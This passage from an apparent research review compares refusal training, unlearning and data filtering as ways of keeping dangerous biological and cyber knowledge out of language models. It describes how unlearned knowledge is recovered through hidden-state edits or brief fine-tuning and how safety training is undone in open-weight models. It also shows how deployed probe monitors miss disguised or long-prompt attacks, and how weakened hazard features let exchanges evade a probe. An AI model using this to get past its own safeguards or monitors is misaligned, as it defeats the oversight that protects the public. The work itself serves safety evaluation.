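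| RMU | 28% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| ILU-RMU | 34% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| NPO | 27% | 56.4% | 49.3% |
| IDK-AP | 35% | 42.1% | 40.4% |

For ILU-RMU, then, refusing and hiding knowledge are separate mechanisms. The evidence for this is good but covers only one checkpoint. The result still shows that an auditor could disable a model's refusals, find that the model still couldn't answer, and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

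The project also checked the recovered models' written answers, which were less alarming than their scores. Among RMU and ILU-RMU answers that changed after the hidden states were altered, only 40% to 47% included reasoning that supported the right option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice or was irrelevant to it. The NPO checkpoint's score more than doubled, but it produced incoherent text regardless of the question.

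Part of this incoherence came from the unlearning itself. Even on questions that the RMU checkpoints answered correctly both before and after the intervention, only 60% to 63% of the explanations were coherent. The samples were small, but Łucki and colleagues saw something similar in their own RMU model, which often gave confident, wrong answers in conversation after its test score had recovered. Benchmark accuracy shows that information remains in a model, but it overstates how much of that information a person could use.

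### What a model says after it forgets

Suppressing an answer does not determine what the model will say instead. If a model gives the right name a 90% probability before unlearning and 1% afterward, the other 89 percentage points have to go to other words, and the training objective does not specify which. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the gibberish and the invented answers of unlearned models to this lack of a specified replacement.

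When Anthropic researchers interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. It had lost one fact but kept enough related knowledge to produce a plausible substitute.

A wrong answer to a dangerous request is less useful to an attacker than a correct one, but it can be less safe than a refusal for other users. A nursing student who asks about a dangerous pathogen could receive an invented answer with no sign that it is wrong, whereas a refusal would at least tell the student to look elsewhere.

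*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in models that process both images and text. The models first learned portraits and biographies of fictional people, then had to forget some of these people. Methods that suppressed the answers often led the models to invent details. Methods based on refusal made the models decline open questions, but the models could still pick the right answer from a list.

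Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning should produce "honest ignorance", where a model no longer has the information, admits this when asked, and still answers everything else. Their training loss has two separate parts. One lowers the probability of only the words that contain the answer, such as a person's name. The other trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is instructed to treat the information as unavailable. They block the forgotten name from the copy's predictions because the model might otherwise relearn it from the copy.

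On multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 49.2% to 1.7%, while NPO left it at 48.3%. A model that had lost the information would still pick some right answers by chance, so a score near zero may mean that the model still uses the information to avoid the right answer. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that making a model rank the right answer last only stores the knowledge in reverse. Refusals that count as wrong answers could also explain the low score.

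The results were weaker on held-out questions. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 61.7% to 5.0% on the questions used for forgetting, but only from 60.8% to 40.0% on the held-out ones. It seems to have learned to avoid particular questions more thoroughly than it lost the facts needed to answer them.

### Unlearning can damage refusal

The Llama-3 checkpoints also show that removing knowledge can weaken refusals. The model refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests before unlearning, and the IDK-AP checkpoint refused none of them. IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it doesn't know the answer to questions on the forgotten subject, which might be expected to make it more reluctant to answer. The harmful requests covered many subjects besides biology, and the checkpoint presumably kept its knowledge of those.

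*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) studied the same side effect with a better comparison. Sweeney first taught small models, mostly with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, secret codes for named projects, then trained them to refuse requests about those projects. Sweeney also trained a version of each model that had never learned the codes but went through the same refusal training, and used it as the standard for perfect removal.

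The comparison rests on a refusal margin *m*, the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a compliant reply. An edited model's score is

score = (*m* after editing − *m* before) / (*m* of the model that never learned − *m* before)

A score of 1 means the edited model refuses as readily as one that never learned the codes, and 0 means editing made no difference. If the margin was 2 before editing, 1 after editing and 4 in the model that never learned the codes, the score would be −0.5.

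Gradient ascent, applied after the refusal training, pushed the score far below 1 in every configuration. Sweeney explains this with a local approximation. A small step of size *a* changes the refusal loss by about

*ag* + ½*a*²*k*

where *g* is the slope of the loss in the direction of the step and *k* is its curvature. Refusal training has already brought the loss close to a minimum, so *g* is near zero. If *k* is positive, moving either way makes the loss rise, much as every path from the bottom of a valley leads uphill. This accounts for the direction of the damage but not for its size.

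The damage is not inevitable. The simplest alternative is to subtract the weight changes made when the model learned the codes. Sweeney improved on this by also correcting for how the later refusal training had altered those changes. The correction raised the score by between 0.33 and 0.44 in the three main models. The codes remained about as hard to identify, with results close to chance both with and without the correction.

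Sweeney's set-up also bears on whether refusal requires answer content. Sweeney treats a negative score as a weaker refusal than before editing, which makes sense only if the models that never learned the codes had a larger margin, and so were more inclined to refuse, than the models that knew them. To refuse, they needed to recognise the project's name but did not need to know its code. The case is artificial, since training taught the models to refuse for those names and a random code is much simpler than a method for enhancing a pathogen, but it directly compares models that knew an answer with similar models that didn't.

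### Combining erasure with refusal

Yang and colleagues propose a different way to combine the two. Their method, Distinguishable Deletion, tries to leave the model without a strong preference for any answer on the forgotten subject, rather than suppressing particular answers. It then uses that lack of preference as the cue to refuse.

They measure the preference with a quantity called free energy. If *z* is the logit, or raw score, of each possible next word, then at the standard setting

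*E* = −log Σ *e*^*z*

Low energy is meant to indicate that the model is giving a confident, structured answer, and high energy that it is choosing words more or less at random. With a vocabulary of three words, logits of (6, 1, 1) give an energy of about −6.0, and logits of (1, 1, 1) give about −2.1. Training raises the energy on material to be forgotten and keeps it lower elsewhere. The system then refuses any question that produces an energy above a set threshold.

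Yang and colleagues report average gains of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models over earlier methods, across three benchmarks that include WMDP. The method also gives the user a coherent refusal instead of gibberish.

Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, though, because it can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Subtracting the same number from every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of (2, −3, −3) give the same probabilities as (6, 1, 1), but an energy of about −2.0 instead of −6.0. A model could in principle cross the threshold while preferring the right answer as strongly as before. The recovery tests that exposed RMU could check whether training takes this shortcut.

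If the method works as intended, the system refuses because the model has no confident answer, which is a different basis from a refusal-trained model's. It doesn't need to detect that answering would cause harm. Its refusals are closer to the knowledge-based refusals that Son and colleagues compared with safety refusals.

### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge by never teaching it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

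The models trained on filtered data also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. RMU models, however, regained most of their accuracy after brief training on text that did not contain the answers. This difference is the best available evidence that unlearning tends to hide knowledge that filtering would keep a model from learning.

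The filtered models still needed to refuse harmful requests, because they could use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it might when a model has a search tool. A model that has never learned a method can therefore still help someone apply it, unless it recognises the request as harmful and declines.

Filtering seems to be less effective against skills than against facts. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The gain from general progress was several times larger than the loss from filtering, probably because much of hacking is programming and problem-solving that a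 developer would want to keep.

Arguably, filtering could also make a model worse at avoiding harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. The more toxic text a model was trained on, the more clearly its hidden states separated toxicity from other concepts. The models trained on toxic text produced more of it at first. But when the researchers steered them away from toxicity, the models balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained only on clean text.

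This fits the experiment in which Claude became more likely to say "France" after losing its early representation of France. A model needs some representation of what it is supposed to avoid, and seeing examples can sharpen that representation. But the result came from steering, so it does not show that ordinary training would have made the models better at refusing.

Toxicity also differs from dangerous knowledge in what a model must have read to recognise it. Toxic language is a way of writing, so any example of it is itself harmful. But a model can learn from news reports and public-health advice that a pathogen is dangerous and that people might misuse it, without reading how to make it spread more easily. Filtering out such instructions need not remove the hazard topic or the harm judgement, if the developer leaves the reports and advice in. Atil and colleagues found that toxicity and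 dangerous knowledge also call for different unlearning methods. An objective like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%.

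## Comparing a refusal-trained model with an unlearned one

A developer could make two versions of one model, training the first to refuse requests about dangerous pathogens and the second to unlearn the subject. No single score can rank them, because the first is meant to refuse and the second is meant to have no usable answer. An evaluator has to test each property separately and decide which one matters for the people who will have access.

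### Who has to be stopped

The evaluator should decide what access an attacker is assumed to have before running any tests, because that determines which failures count. Someone who can only chat with a model can reword a request but can't edit hidden states or retrain the model. For that attacker, the invented biographies that leaked under reworded questions are a more relevant warning than the recovery of RMU models.

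Someone who holds the weights can do all of these things in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early case in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The developer can't reliably repair the damage afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix only works if the people running the copies choose to install it.

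Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that researchers have removed a closed model's protections through such a service. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the evaluator should include retraining tests even though the weights are private.

### Selective refusal on matched prompts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on dangerous prompts, so the evaluator also needs harmless prompts that resemble them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) provides 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Some of the harmless prompts ask for widely known facts about dangerous subjects. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, and some avoid naming a pathogen or toxin, which makes it harder for a model to pass by reacting to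 keywords.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 64.6% on prompts it should refuse and 97.2% on prompts it should answer. If the model itself did all the refusing, the selectivity bound requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.62 between its internal states for the two sets.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* summarises results for 52 models. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model refused as many as half. Nearly all the models answered almost every harmless prompt, and most of the mistaken refusals involved prompts close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. An evaluator should report those prompts separately, because pooling them with easy biology questions would hide the errors.

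Scores also change without a new model release. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% over about three months, which SecureBio attributes to new blocks outside the model. The evaluator should record the date of each test, repeat it later, and note whether the model or a filter refused. Checking whether the unlearned model still refuses requests on unrelated dangerous subjects is also useful, since the IDK-AP checkpoint stopped refusing those too.

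### Harm judgement within one topic and in new words

A probe that separates questions about pathogens from questions about cooking may be detecting only the topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them to 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic and had similar phrasing but asked for different things. For instance, analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation involves much the same vocabulary as adapting it for an attack.

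The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad sets to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At thresholds Schwarz fixed in advance, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. An auditor using such a probe might misclassify most of a nursing student's questions as harmful.

Training on matched pairs raised the probes' AUROC to at least 0.98 in the three models tested. But classifiers given only the text of the requests reached about 0.95 with the same kind of training. The evaluator should therefore run a text-only classifier as a baseline, because a probe that barely beats it is weak evidence that the model itself has classified the request as dangerous.

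New wording matters for the same reason. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but detected at most 43% of the harmful requests in two other datasets. They also made harmful requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread. The probes classed 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious.

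If the harm signal survives both tests, the evaluator can steer it to find out whether the model uses it, as Zhao and colleagues did with the cake and the bomb.

### Answer content, and how fast it returns

Multiple-choice scores can overstate or understate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of training data, had to correct for shortcuts that let models answer such questions without the knowledge. An unlearned model can also lose the ability to pick the right letter while still giving the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a cloze test, in which a model completes a statement instead of choosing from lettered options.

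Written answers are better evidence of what a user could obtain than multiple-choice scores. The evaluator can ask safe questions that require similar expertise and have specialists grade the replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a grading method that would suit this comparison, listing criteria for each question and counting a reply as harmful if its score was at least half that of a model without safeguards. Suppose the original model meets 12 criteria and the unlearned one meets 3. The unlearned model has kept a quarter of the measured content, even if its multiple-choice score is at chance.

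To test whether the knowledge is still there, the evaluator should train the unlearned model briefly on text that doesn't contain the answers, then test it at intervals. Training on text that does contain the answers instead measures how much work an attacker would need to teach the model again. The evaluator should also give the same training to a similar model that never learned the material, because some of the improvement may come from getting better at the test.

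*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning, but also says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. If an evaluator restores the knowledge in 500 steps, a more skilled attacker might need fewer.

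### Whether the model can still spot a hazard

Removing dangerous material can also remove the ability to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of training data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it. The evaluator should check whether each model can still warn a user about a pathogen and notice a hazard in a document.

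Wintermute and colleagues offer a useful format for the document test. They told the model that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, then asked it to accept or refuse and to choose its reasons from a fixed list. A refusal of a hazardous task counted as correct only if at least one reason matched a human reviewer's, so a model got less credit for refusing without identifying the hazard. The document test matters especially for unlearned and filtered models, which may still be able to apply dangerous instructions that a user supplies.

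The same result can mean different things for the two methods.

| Result | Refusal-trained model | Unlearned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard topic is active | Expected | Compatible with removal, and some methods rely on it |
| A harm judgement is present | Expected, and a good sign | Useful, but says nothing about whether the answers are gone |
| It refuses dangerous prompts and answers matched harmless ones | The method works as intended | A useful second defence |
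| The evaluator can recover answer content | Expected, and serious if likely attackers could do the same | Counts against the claim of removal |
| Answers return after training on text without them | Expected | The method hid the knowledge |
| It misses a hazard in a document | Its refusals may depend on wording | The removal may have cost it this ability |

### Validating a flag for weak refusals

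An evaluator who also wants to use a flag like DeLeeuw's, which marks refusals with active hazard features, would need to run the experiment missing from the audit. The evaluator collects refusals, records which ones the flag marks, rewords every request in the same ways and counts how many refusals fail. Whoever judges the new replies should not know which refusals were flagged.

The numbers below are invented. The flag marks 116 of 200 refusals, the same 58% share that DeLeeuw found in Gemma 2.

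| Invented outcome | Flagged refusals that fail | Unflagged refusals that fail | Ratio of the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flag is uninformative | 12 of 116 (10.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 0.97 |
| The flag marks a higher risk | 40 of 116 (34.5%) | 8 of 84 (9.5%) | 3.6 |

In the uninformative case, flagged refusals fail no more often than the others, so hazard activity gives no reason to distrust them. With so few failures, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.4 to 2.2, so ruling out a modest effect would require a larger sample.

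In the higher-risk case, the range is about 1.8 to 7.3, and the flagged refusals include 40 of the 48 failures. An evaluator with limited time would do well to examine those flagged first. But 76 of the 116 flagged refusals still hold, so it would be wrong to call every flagged refusal shallow.

Even a ratio of 3.6 would not show that hazard activity makes refusals weak, because the flagged requests might be easier to reword. The evaluator should therefore compare refusals of similar requests. Another flag worth testing would mark any refusal whose text names the hazard, which takes much less computation. If that flag predicts failure equally well, using the hidden states does not improve the prediction.

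A high benchmark score can't replace this experiment. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even an AUROC of 0.998 doesn't guarantee that a monitor is identifying malicious content.

### Safeguards that need hazard features

A developer whose model fails DeLeeuw's audit could train it until its hazard features stop activating. That might improve the score, but it could also disable safeguards that rely on those features. In early work at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built bioweapons classifiers from SAE features, including one for mentions of dangerous pathogens (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). Because people can inspect the features, the researchers also noticed that a classifier treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness.

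Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since developed probes for production systems. Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, uses a linear probe to monitor every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

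final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version. It used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The probe and the external classifiers made different mistakes, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone.

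Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a harmful exchange gets a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of 1, and that the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. The final score is 2.65, so the exchange is blocked. If training weakened the hazard features enough to lower the probe score to −2, the final score would be −0.65 and the exchange would go through. It might never reach the classifier, because the probe decides which exchanges to send on.

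The developer could retrain the probe on whatever signs of harm remained, so the damage would depend on how much information the training had removed. Suppressing the features only during refusals would be safer, since refusals contain little for the monitor to detect. But the training might also weaken the features in replies where the model complies, which is where monitoring depends on them.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained Google DeepMind's probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The probe they selected scores short stretches of text, ten tokens long by default, and uses the highest score. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

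| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Using the probe for clear cases and passing about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The disguised requests remain a serious weakness, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

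A probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined tokens. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, probably because harmless text diluted the signal.

### Choosing refusal training, unlearning or both

Refusal training works best when the developer keeps control of the model and some users have a legitimate need for the knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Unlearning would withhold the answer from every user, whereas a refusal-trained model can answer or refuse depending on the context. Because users can invent that context, Wybitul proposes that providers verify who is asking. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85%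 of queries.

Once the weights are public, refusal training alone offers little protection. The model still contains the answers, an attacker can easily undo the training, and the developer can no longer require users to run a filter or a probe. Public weights also make refusals in closed models less effective. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, so an attacker whom a closed model refuses may soon find an open-weight one that will answer.

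The strongest case for unlearning is that an attacker can't extract an answer the model doesn't contain. Most current unlearning methods fall well short of fully removing the knowledge, and filtering the training data comes closer. But imperfect unlearning can still help against someone with only chat access. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal and the model still can't produce the dangerous answer, the attacker has gained little, even if a researcher with the weights could restore the knowledge.

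Using both makes sense when some knowledge is too dangerous for almost anyone and other knowledge is useful to scientists. Marshall and colleagues recommend keeping a narrow set of catastrophic material out of training data and refusing general users who ask about it. Verified researchers could access a broader set of dual-use knowledge, and everyone could ask about ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering also works well with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own hidden states on harmful text. Circuit breaking made it harder for the filtered models to use dangerous facts in a prompt. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.
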